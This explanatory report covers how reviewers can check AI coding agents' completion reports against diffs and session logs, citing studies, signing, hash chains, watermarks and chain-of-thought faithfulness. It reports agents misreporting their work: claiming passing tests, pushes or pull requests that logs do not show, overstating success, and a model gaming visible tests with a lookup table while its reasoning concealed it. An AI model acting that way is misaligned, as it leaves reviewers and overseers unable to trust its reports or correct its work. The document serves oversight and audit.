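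2. Compare the command with the one the project normally uses, and look for file names or filters that narrow the run.
3. Confirm that the run finished. Read the exit code together with the command, in case a vertical bar or `|| true` has hidden a failure.
4. Read how many tests passed, failed and were skipped. If the total has dropped since an earlier run, find out why.
5. Make sure the last full run came after the last edit, including any edit made in a follow-up.
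6. Check the diff for changes to the tests themselves. Deleting a test or loosening what it expects can turn a failure into a pass.
7. Look at the setup output and network settings if a test failed to connect, or if the agent blamed the environment.
8. Pick out the test that would fail if the requested change were missing. If there isn't one, try the new behaviour by hand.
9. Run the full set of tests on a fresh copy of the final commit, outside the agent's sandbox. Many teams have a service that does this automatically for every pull request. Its result is better evidence than the agent's own run, provided the agent did not also change the service's configuration.

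## Completion reports and pull-request descriptions

Reviewers usually see the claim "all tests pass" in the agent's completion report or in the pull-request description, which is often a version of the report. They can check statements about the code against the diff and statements about what the agent did against the log. Both checks are necessary because a description that matches the diff can still include a test run that never happened.

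### What the four products write

When Copilot finishes, it summarizes its changes in the body of the pull request. It can follow the project's own template, as GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025). According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, the description may also list resources that Copilot could not access and suggest remedies, which would help a reviewer interpret a failed connection. Copilot revises the title and body as it responds to review comments, as GitHub explains in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025), so a returning reviewer should reread the description.

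Not every Copilot session ends in a pull request, although Amplifying described one for every task. Copilot opens one automatically when a user assigns it a GitHub issue. In a session started from the agents panel, Copilot pushes code to a branch, and the user can request a pull request in the prompt or open one from the session log.

According to Devin's *Pull Request Templates*, the default description has a single section on what changed and why, written for someone who has not seen the diff. Devin also adds a link to the session and the name of the person who requested the work. Administrators have been able to turn these off since 13 November (Devin release notes, 2026). An older version of the template page, *GitHub Pull Request Templates*, also listed a "Review & Testing Checklist" and notes among the default sections. A team that wants a checklist now has to put it in a template.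 Devin looks for a Devin-specific template before the one for human authors, so a team can require more detail from the agent than from its staff.

Jules's closing summary, described earlier, consists mostly of measurements such as running time. These leave little room for false claims but don't show whether the code works. The user then publishes a branch or a pull request. The name on the pull request doesn't show who wrote the code, because Google lists Jules as the creator if Jules publishes the pull request and the user as the author if the user opens it by hand from the branch.

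Codex's report, as OpenAI described it at launch, includes the terminal citations discussed earlier.

### Descriptions compared with diffs

Three studies from 2026 examine how well agents describe their changes. All three use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor, but not Jules. The agents' pull requests in the dataset's most widely used part date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe much older models than those now in use.

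Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 closed pull requests. Their score combines three rough checks:

$$s = 0.3\,s_{\text{scope}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{files}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{task}}$$

Here, $s_{\text{scope}}$ measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, $s_{\text{files}}$ measures whether the kinds of files it mentions appear in the diff, and $s_{\text{task}}$ measures whether its wording suits the type of task. The researchers flagged scores below 0.61, a threshold they tuned on 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a description that claims new tests when the diff contains none could score 0 on files and 1 on the other two checks, for an overall score of 0.6, and be flagged. A description that fails only the length check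 would score 0.7 and would not be flagged.

The researchers flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The share was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for Codex and 8.7% for Copilot. They also classified 432 descriptions with a full or partial mismatch. In 45.4% of these, the main problem was "phantom changes", their term for changes that the description claimed but the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or incomplete text.

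Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The accepted ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if flagged and 16.0 hours if not. The researchers suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust, but the acceptance gap depends heavily on Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only eight of those 234 merged. Without Copilot, the paper's figures give acceptance rates of roughly 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the others.

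Many of the Copilot cases may be unfinished work. Copilot updates the description after it completes its first run, so a session that stops early could leave a description of planned changes and no code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which fits this explanation. A maintainer would reject an empty pull request however well the agent described it.

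The difference in merge time is also less reliable than it looks from the averages. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that were merged, and those 112 averaged about 34 hours. The other three therefore seem to have been very slow and to account for much of the 55.8-hour average. Codex is the only agent with a statistically significant difference, 38.6 hours against 5.7. The association with both outcomes remained when the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size of change, but they do not claim that poor descriptions caused it.

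The 1.7% figure probably undercounts clear mismatches. In the hand-labelled sample, the score caught 55% of them, and 26% of its flags were false alarms. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the true share would be about 2.4%. The method also cannot verify that the code behaves as described. If an agent edits a rounding function and wrongly reports that refunds now round correctly, all three checks can pass.

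### Agents' descriptions compared with people's

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used language models to convert each description and diff into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measured how similar the two were. Texts on related subjects should score close to 1. By this measure, agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly better than people's did. The average score was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people with a model named CodeBERT, and 0.825 and 0.782 with a related model, GraphCodeBERT.

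The study does not report scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, so it is hard to judge how good a score of 0.936 is. Even the lowest CodeBERT score for an agent was 0.72, so good and poor matches may have similar scores.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that people described whole pull requests slightly better than agents did. In samples of 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people, the median similarity between the description and the commit messages was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. Agents scored higher when individual commit messages were compared with the code, at 0.72 against 0.68. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits well but struggle to summarize several together. That can explain only some cases, because the median pull request by an agent had just one commit to summarize.

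Pham and Ghaleb also compared the description with the commit messages rather than with the diff. An agent normally writes both the description and the commit messages, so they will match if it invents the same change in each.

These findings are compatible with Gong and colleagues'. A few bad descriptions hardly affect an average. If 1.7% of descriptions each scored 0.2 lower than they otherwise would, the mean would fall by only 0.003. Ogenrwot and Businge also included only merged pull requests, which left out most of the mismatched ones because maintainers had rejected them. Among the merged pull requests in Gong and colleagues' data, 115 of 18,397 (0.6%) had a flag.

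Third, a description can be close in meaning to its diff and still be false, so similarity is a poor test of accuracy. "Adds tests for refunds" is close in meaning to a diff that changes refund code and adds no tests. When Gong and colleagues used an embedding model to detect inaccurate descriptions, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the labelled sample were correct. It seems that agents usually describe the right change and that a small share of descriptions are badly wrong. The three studies cannot show how often a generally accurate description contains one false sentence.

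### How much of a session the report covers

Statements about testing, pushing and deploying describe what the agent did, so checking them requires a log. The main source for this research is SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions. Developers chose to record the sessions with a command-line tool called Entire and pushed the logs to public repositories.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed a release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions, 355,942 tool calls and 205 repositories. Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions and Codex for 3.6%. The results mostly describe Claude Code, generally with a developer in the conversation, and may not carry over to background agents.

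The researchers took the last message of each session as its report and used a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract its claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or command, a program picked the first log entry containing that name. A language model handled the claims that the rules could not place. For a log $L$ and a report $R$, omission is

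$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \exists\, c \in R,\ \mathrm{match}(c) = a\}|}{|L|}$$

The numerator is the number of actions $a$ that at least one claim $c$ refers to. Mean omission was 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, so reports referred to 9.4% of the actions on average.

That sounds alarming, but brevity explains most of it. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, a session of that size has an omission of at least

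$$1 - \frac{4}{59} \approx 0.932$$

An honest report with four claims would still omit 93% of the actions. The mean omission rate of 0.906 is lower because some sessions are short. The matching rule also treats a sentence such as "renamed the function in twelve files" as a reference to one edit and counts the other eleven as omissions. Many of the omitted actions are file searches that few readers would want in a report.

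Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report must be shorter than the log, but think the size of the gap matters. They also measured recoverability, or how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each report without the log and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored each list with F1, which is twice the number of matching items divided by the combined length of the list and the log. The mean F1 was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

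Length limits this score too. If a reader correctly infers one action from each of four claims and the log contains 59 actions, F1 is $2 \times 4 / (4 + 59) \approx 0.127$, close to the median. A low score therefore doesn't mean the report misled anyone.

Neither measure works well as a warning sign. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a statistically clear difference but far too small to help a reviewer pick out bad sessions. Recoverability was unrelated to how closely the agent followed its plan.

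### Reports that resemble the plan

An agent that changes course might still describe the work it originally intended to do. To test this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or subagents, and other. They compared the sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a plan $P$, the divergence between plan and execution is

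$$\mathrm{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

It is 0 if the log contains every planned step in order and 1 if it contains none of them. The repair index then measures whether the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads, edits, reads again and edits again, but never runs anything. Its report is "Updated the function. All tests pass", which becomes the sequence write, execute. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps match the plan, but only one matches the log, so repair is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

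Mean divergence between plan and execution was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log. In the 2,327 of these that also had a report, repair had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7%, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.548), and reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work when execution departed furthest from the plan.

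The formulas guarantee part of this pattern. A planned step that also appears in the log can support the report's fit to both, so only planned steps missing from the log can push repair above zero. This gives an upper limit:

$$\mathrm{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|}\,\mathrm{Div}(P,L)$$

Repair cannot be positive when divergence is zero, and with the median six planned steps and four claims, it cannot exceed 1.5 times divergence. These limits would hold even for a report taken from an unrelated session. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but it does not remove the limits. Comparing the real reports with ones swapped between sessions would show how much of the correlation reflects how agents write.

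The action types are also too broad to catch some false claims. If the agent in the example had run a text search from the command line after its last edit, the log would contain an "execute" step, and divergence and repair would both be zero even though no test had run. The study supports a modest warning that when an agent has changed course, a reviewer should check whether the report still describes the original plan.

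### Claims without support in the log

False claims matter more to a reviewer than omitted file searches, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's automatic method failed to detect them reliably. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that their rules could not classify. A human coder then judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model labeled 67% as supported, and the coder only 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

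The researchers reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They regard that figure as a lower bound because the model was too lenient. The hand-coded sample cannot be used to estimate the rate instead, because it contained only claims that the rules had failed to match and the researchers had balanced it across the model's verdicts.

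Some agents reported work that their logs did not show. One report ended with "All tests pass", but the log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files. Another agent reported pushing its changes when it had only viewed the diff and the repository's status. A third announced "Created PR #117" after inspecting an automated run and reading configuration files, but it had run no command that would have created a pull request. Other claims matched the log. For example, one agent reported committing a merge, and its log contained the merge, commit and push commands.

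Most of the failed claims were about outcomes. Outcome claims made up 32.0% of all claims in the study, and they are harder to check than claims about actions. A program can link "edited the configuration" to an edit, as several research tools do, but "the bug is fixed" has to be linked to a check that could have shown the bug was still there.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate of how common the problem is. It also uses SWE-chat, but people annotated the claims. One author compared the reports with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They labeled a claim unfaithful only if there was contrary evidence or it asserted something specific that went beyond the records, so a missing test alone was not enough. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one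 unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

This is consistent with the 1.7% of pull requests in Gong and colleagues' study. They scored each description as a whole for gross mismatch, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a report if a single claim failed. Many of the failed claims also concern tests, pushes or running services, which a reviewer cannot confirm from a diff. For a reviewer deciding how far to trust a completion report, 37% is the more relevant figure, though it comes from developers who volunteered their logs and may differ for other users and products.

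To study what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases in which a user challenged the agent and it admitted the error. A claim could belong to more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example from a report | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overstated success** | 69.3% | "Done", after 225 passing tests and a push | The push went to a different repository from the one the pull request used |
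| **Misreported observation** | 13.3% | "All clean", after a code check | The agent had filtered the output to a line showing only that the check had run; a later check found a formatting error |
| **Faulty explanation** | 12.4% | An audio component "doesn't carry audio data" | No test had isolated that component as the cause of the silence |
| **Misattributed evidence** | 8.3% | Production is "deployed and healthy" | The healthy result belonged to an older version |

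In most of these examples, the agent had done real work but claimed more than its results established. Such errors are harder to spot than an invented test run because the log contains the passing test or successful push that the reviewer expects. The earlier questions about which version and environment a test covers also apply to pushes and deployments. The shares in the table describe errors that users noticed, so less visible kinds may be more common than it suggests.

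After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because some cases took much longer. With a background agent, the delay could be longer if the user has started other work before discovering the error.

### When a report deserves more trust

Controlled experiments suggest that it is fairly rare for an agent to claim that tests passed without running any. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and coding tool on six small scenarios, three times each. It counted runs in which the agent claimed passing tests without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five of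 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. The scenarios used small repositories and one-line instructions, so longer sessions may produce more errors.

An agent can also run the tests every time and still overstate its success. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. Two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the author's software could read the tool calls. The author still confirmed 13 overclaims across the experiment, including two in a set of tasks where the agent claimed completion and the code passed none of the hidden tests.

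Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, but with so few reports, the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the coding agent vouched for code without having run the final version. The same thing happened in the invoice example, where the agent edited the code after its last test.

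The wording of a report can make such gaps easier to see. Yang and colleagues propose that reports include, for each important claim, the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a simulated client and told the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. They suggest that the agent could have reported the 19-millisecond test and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." Teams using Copilot or Devin can ask for these details in a pull-request template. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports help reviewers make better decisions.

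## Linking a commit to its session and keeping the log

To check a report against the log, a reviewer first has to find the log, which may be long after the merge. Suppose refund totals turn out to be a cent off six months after the agent's invoice fix. A programmer can run `git blame` on the rounding function to see which commit last changed each line. They then need to find the session that produced the commit and the log entry where the agent made the edit.

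The first step can fail. If a colleague has since reformatted the line, `git blame` returns the reformatting commit, and the programmer has to look further back. Many teams also "squash" a pull request when they merge it, replacing its commits with a single new one.

### Copilot's link in each commit

GitHub lists Copilot as the author of the cloud agent's commits and the person who started the task as co-author. Since March 2026, Copilot has also added an `Agent-Logs-Url` line to each commit message, with the address of the session log. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes this as a permanent link for code review and later audits.

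Git stores the commit message inside the commit, so a session link in the message is copied with the repository. A pull-request description stays on GitHub, where people can edit it. But the link still points to GitHub and is useful only to someone with access to the session there.

After a squash, the link to the session survives only if the new commit's message includes it. Otherwise the programmer has to find the original commits through the pull request. Copilot's commits from before March 2026 have no such link, and adding one would mean rewriting the project's commit history.

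The co-author line names the person who asked for the work, but that person may not have read the code. If someone stops a Copilot session, the commits it has already pushed remain, so a commit may link to a session that ended before the agent ran its tests or wrote a report.

### Finding a session in Codex, Jules and Devin

A Codex pull request carries the developer's name, so the name does not show whether the work is the agent's or the developer's. The reviewer can follow the link to the task if the description has one, or otherwise ask the developer. OpenAI also provides audit logs through its Compliance API, which it lists for the Enterprise and Edu plans but not for the cheaper ones.

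A commit identifies Jules's work more reliably than a pull request does, because Google lists Jules as a commit author on any branch the agent publishes, whoever opens the pull request. `git blame` can therefore identify the agent, but not the session. To find the right task, a programmer could compare the commit with the branch name and commit message in Jules's closing summary.

If a pull request lacks the usual session link, enterprise customers can look up the session through Devin's API. Each session record has fields for the session's URL, the URL and state of each pull request, the user, and any parent or child sessions. The sample record has no field for a commit, so the programmer has to find the commit's pull request first and then use it to find the session.

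The documented request for this record requires a session identifier, which the programmer doesn't have. A company could collect the records in advance and build an index from pull requests to sessions. The index should include child sessions, because the edit may have happened in one of them. Reading the records requires enterprise-level permission, so an ordinary reviewer may need an administrator's help.

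### Who can open a log, and for how long

In *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, the Microsoft employee jorgebalderas (2025) wrote that GitHub Copilot keeps the coding agent's session logs for the life of the account. The post does not specify whether this is the individual's account or the organization's, which could matter when an employee leaves. GitHub's "permanent" link from a commit to its session log is useful only while the log exists.

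Users can archive a Copilot cloud session to remove it from their list, but they cannot delete it. By default, anyone with access to the repository can open the session. GitHub mentions no exception for public repositories, so teams that use them should check what outsiders can see.

According to Visual Studio Code's *Save, sync, and query session history*, sessions that run on a developer's own computer and sync to GitHub are instead private by default until the user shares them, and turning off syncing does not delete what has already synced. Users can delete these local sessions.

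Copilot's defaults for cloud sessions help a reviewer who joined the team after the work was done. They are a drawback if a user pasted confidential information into a request or if filtering missed a password in the log. Colleagues can read each other's cloud sessions, but users can ask Copilot questions only about sessions they started themselves.

OpenAI lists data-retention controls for Codex's Enterprise and Edu plans but doesn't specify a retention period there. Devin's API shows whether a session is archived, but the sample record has no deletion date. The reported schedule for closing Jules has no end date for the read-only period. Links to a closed service may stop working, so teams that may need a Jules log later should export it and store it with the commit identifier.

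### Sending Copilot's records to an audit system

In July 2026, GitHub began letting some GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers stream session logs so they can keep their own copies. The customers must use "enterprise managed users", meaning that the company controls its employees' GitHub accounts. The feature covers the cloud agent and Copilot in the terminal and several code editors. According to GitHub's documentation, it is in public preview and is also available to enterprises that store their data in a chosen region.

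An administrator can have GitHub stream session data to the system that collects the company's security logs. GitHub lists prompts, responses and tool calls as examples of the data but doesn't mention the results of those calls, so a company that wants to keep test output should check a few records for it before relying on the stream.

Enterprise owners can instead request the data through a REST interface, which returns only the last 48 hours. If a script runs on Friday morning and next at 9:00 on Monday, it misses any sessions between Friday's run and 9:00 on Saturday. Those sessions would still be on GitHub, but the company's archive would have a gap. Running the script daily leaves a day's margin for a failed run.

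GitHub's audit log also links actions to sessions. For an event such as the creation of a pull request, it records that the actor was an agent and who initiated the event. If the event came from an agent session, the log includes that session's identifier, so an auditor can trace some actions that did not produce a commit.

### What a signature on a commit proves

The author's name on a Git commit is just text. In June 2025, the blogger safnet (2025) copied Copilot's details from a genuine commit into another commit, which GitHub showed under Copilot's name. The copy had no green "Verified" badge, but neither did the agent's genuine commits, because the agent could not sign them. The blogger had to turn off the repository's signature requirement before accepting the agent's pull request.

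Copilot's cloud agent has signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). These commits have the "Verified" badge, and repositories that require signatures can accept them. A recent commit with Copilot's name but no badge is suspicious, although an innocent rewrite of the project's history can also remove a signature.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. For a Git commit, it has roughly this form:

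$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_K(t, p, a, m)$$

Here, $K$ is the secret key, $t$ is a fingerprint of all the files, $p$ identifies the preceding commits, $a$ contains the names and times, and $m$ is the message. If anyone changes a line of code or a word of the message, the signature is no longer valid. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the commit came from the key's holder and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the code works or that the message is accurate.

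The signature also covers the `Agent-Logs-Url` line, because that line is part of $m$. It does not cover the log stored at that address, so if someone changed the log, the commit would still show as verified.

A hash chain can protect the log itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. For log entries $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, the software computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

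so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. Anyone who has kept a trustworthy copy of $h_n$ can detect a later change to any entry. In principle, an agent's software could put the latest fingerprint in the commit message before signing, which would bind the commit to the log up to that point. It would not cover the completion report or anything else that came after the commit.

GitHub's page on managing sessions describes signatures on commits but not on logs. This probably matters little in everyday review, since few reviewers have reason to suspect that someone has edited the log. It matters more in a legal dispute or after a break-in, when a company that streamed its session data can compare its copy with the log on GitHub.

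### TrajMark

Signatures and hashes often get lost when people publish a trajectory in a dataset or copy part of it into a bug report. For such cases, *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark in the agent's actions. Software around the agent holds a secret key and alters some of the actions while the agent works.

One part of the watermark identifies which deployment produced a batch of trajectories. An agent can often inspect a file in two similar ways. Using the key and the file's name, the software selects about 30% of the files and decides which way to inspect each of them. For a selected file $f$, the choice encodes one bit:

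$$b_f = a_f \cdot w \bmod 2$$

Here, $w$ is the deployment's six-bit identifier and $a_f$ is a row of six bits that the software derives from the key and the file name. If $a_f$ is $(1,0,1,0,0,0)$, the result is 0 when the first and third bits of $w$ are equal and 1 when they differ. Another secret bit masks the result. Someone with the key can remove the mask and work out $w$ from enough files, at least ten in the tested configuration.

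The other part detects edits to a single trajectory. The software divides the trajectory into segments around important actions such as edits and test runs. It closes a segment with a "seal", an extra read-only action of one of twelve kinds:

$$\sigma_k = \text{HMAC}_K(k, \sigma_{k-1}, S_k) \bmod 12$$

HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key, $S_k$ is a summary of segment $k$, and $\sigma_{k-1}$ is the previous seal. If someone changes the summarized content without knowing the key, the old seal still fits by chance about one time in twelve. Additional seals cover pairs of segments and the end of the trajectory. Under the paper's assumptions, a change to one segment goes undetected by both its own seal and the pair's seal about one time in 144.

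Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three coding agents with three models. Each combination attempted three batches of 50 tasks, for 1,350 runs in total. They recovered the identifier from all 27 batches, although every batch used the same identifier. When they made a single change to a sealed part of the trajectory, they detected it 95.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

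Detection was weakest when half the actions were randomly deleted from OpenHands trajectories, where it fell to 84.8% with one model. A deletion could remove both an important action and the seal that would have shown it was missing, and many OpenHands trajectories had no final seal as a backup.

The alarms gave only a rough location. After a single random change, the altered place fell within a flagged region 95.8% of the time, but those regions averaged 19.8 actions, almost half the length of an average trajectory. In SWE-agent, one of the three agents, the seals added about seven actions per run, or 22%. Overall, the three agents solved 26.9% of tasks with the watermark and 26.3% without it, so the extra actions did no measurable harm.

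The seals protect the order and type of the important actions and the names of the files involved. They don't cover the text of command output, and for a code reviewer this is their main weakness. In the invoice log, someone could change "1 failed, 211 passed" to "212 passed" without breaking any seal.

TrajMark also does not tie a trajectory to a particular commit, user or session, so a genuine log attached to the wrong commit would still pass the watermark check. Anyone who can check the watermark also has the key needed to forge it, which makes it poor evidence between parties that distrust each other. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed or hash-chained logs wherever the signatures and hashes can stay with the record. Such logs suit the four products better than a watermark, since each vendor already controls both the agent and its log.

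### A common record across tools

A company that uses several agents also has to combine records in different formats. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, propose a shared format, the runtime transaction schema. It has five layers:

| Layer | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity and session** | The session, the tool and a pseudonym for the developer | Session cc-2026-05-12-a41f |
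| **Task context** | The task, its type and the project | TASK-1287, a bug fix |
| **Routing** | The model requested and the model that answered | A request for one model that went to another |
| **Execution** | The time, tokens, status and retries of each request | Second retry; stopped by a rate limit |
| **Outcome** | The resulting commit or pull request, if any | Commit 9f3e2c1, merged |

A task can span several sessions, so the format gives tasks and sessions separate identifiers. This would let a programmer find an abandoned first attempt as well as the session that produced the final commit.

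Hou and colleagues built a prototype that combines the transcript an agent saves on the developer's computer with the log of a gateway, a relay between the agent and the model provider. Over 93 days, the prototype covered 51 sessions and 6,775 requests from the agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. The gateway captured only 91 of the requests, because the others ran under subscriptions that bypassed it.

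The gateway's records and Claude Code's transcript could also differ. In a controlled trace of 60 requests, the gateway recorded that a model called MiniMax-M2.7 had handled them all, while the transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer with only the transcript would have attributed the work to the wrong model.

Neither source recorded whether a session led to an accepted commit. The researchers suggest matching sessions to commits by repository, branch, files and time, but they have not solved this problem. A commit may appear hours after the session's last request, so a program cannot immediately tell an abandoned session from one whose commit is still to come. Copilot's written link makes this matching unnecessary when there is a commit. To find a session that produced none, a reviewer has to start from a list of sessions or an audit event.

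The trial was small, and the researchers have not measured how often the prototype incorrectly matches gateway records to transcript records. The trial also used locally stored transcripts, whereas background agents run on remote machines. To use the format with these agents, a company would need their vendors to export the necessary fields.

A shared record would also make it easy to compare developers by cost or number of retries. To reduce surveillance, Hou and colleagues propose voluntary collection, a ban on ranking individuals and limits on how long companies keep raw transcripts. A short limit would protect developers' privacy, but a company could then delete a log before anyone discovers the bug it would help explain.

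## What session logs leave out

Even if a company keeps every session log and can prove that nobody has altered one, the logs may not show why an agent made a particular edit or what a script did to a shared database. Some of the missing information exists at the vendor or in another system's records, and some never existed as text. The cause of a gap determines where else a reviewer can look and whether watching the session live would have helped.

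### Summaries in place of reasoning

Most current models work through a problem in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. GitHub says Copilot's session log shows "internal reasoning" but doesn't specify whether this is the full chain of thought or a summary. If Copilot is running on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the log probably shows a summary, because neither company returns the full text through its public API.

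According to Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*, a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning, and no setting returns the original. On Claude 5 and later models, even the summary is blank unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that OpenAI's customers can monitor only summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary covered only the closing remarks on how to format the answer.

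Anthropic's documentation includes a coding example from a setting that returns short progress updates and no reasoning. In the update, the model writes "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and announces an edit to `auth.py`. A reviewer learns the model's conclusion, but not how the model confirmed it or whether it considered a token that expires halfway through a request.

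An empty reasoning entry is hard to interpret because the model may have skipped the reasoning, a display setting may have hidden it, or the summary may have failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found up to 80% of reasoning summaries missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that one setting returned empty summaries on three models while the other settings worked. Reasoning is also scarce in collected logs. Only 11.5% of SWE-chat sessions contain a reasoning entry, with a median length of 40 characters.

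Google's Jules API has no field for reasoning. Devin's documented timeline covers commands, edits and browser activity. The short messages in the 2025 Codex log looked like summaries.

Vendors could fill this gap, since they have the full text of the agent's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers show this text to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. Some developers have already shared it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An ordinary code reviewer would not qualify. Asking the agent for its reasoning may not work either, because several current Claude models can refuse to reproduce it in their reply.

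### Whether the reasoning explains the action

Reasoning text is "faithful" if it reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it can fail to do so:

- **Rationalization:** the model has already settled on an answer, such as a particular patch, and writes a plausible justification for it.
- **Scaffolding:** the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more words, but the words don't describe that computation.
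- **Hidden content:** the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader cannot see.

Each of these three problems needs a different test. Researchers can plant a hint and check whether the model admits using it, alter a step and see whether the answer changes, or reword the text and see whether performance drops. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results for all three.

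Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of each written solution, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. If it still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, went wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math, but in 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. When they changed only numbers, the error rate still rose to 64.5% on harder arithmetic.

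The written steps therefore constrained the answer much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Human annotators disagreed with some of the labels on the harder tasks, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. A model trained specifically to reason also followed the altered steps less often. The experiment cannot show whether the original text described what the model computed internally. The results suggest that reviewers should be especially cautious about the reasoning a model writes for a routine edit, because it might have made the same edit whatever it wrote.

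*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested an agent that moved files and had to work out from an announced change which file was now locked. Using its own reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 37 pairs of scenarios and the locked file in 4. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for the opposite situation, the model moved the unlocked file in 4 pairs and the locked file in 39. This is good evidence that reasoning text can drive an agent's actions.

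Text that influences an action can still be wrong or incomplete. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to math problems often came with invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. In a coding experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a small Gemma model learned to pass the visible tests with a lookup table of the expected answers. Its reasoning often contained only generic remarks about debugging, so a reviewer would often have found the table only in the diff. Changes to the training made the model mention the table more often but didn't necessarily stop it from using one.

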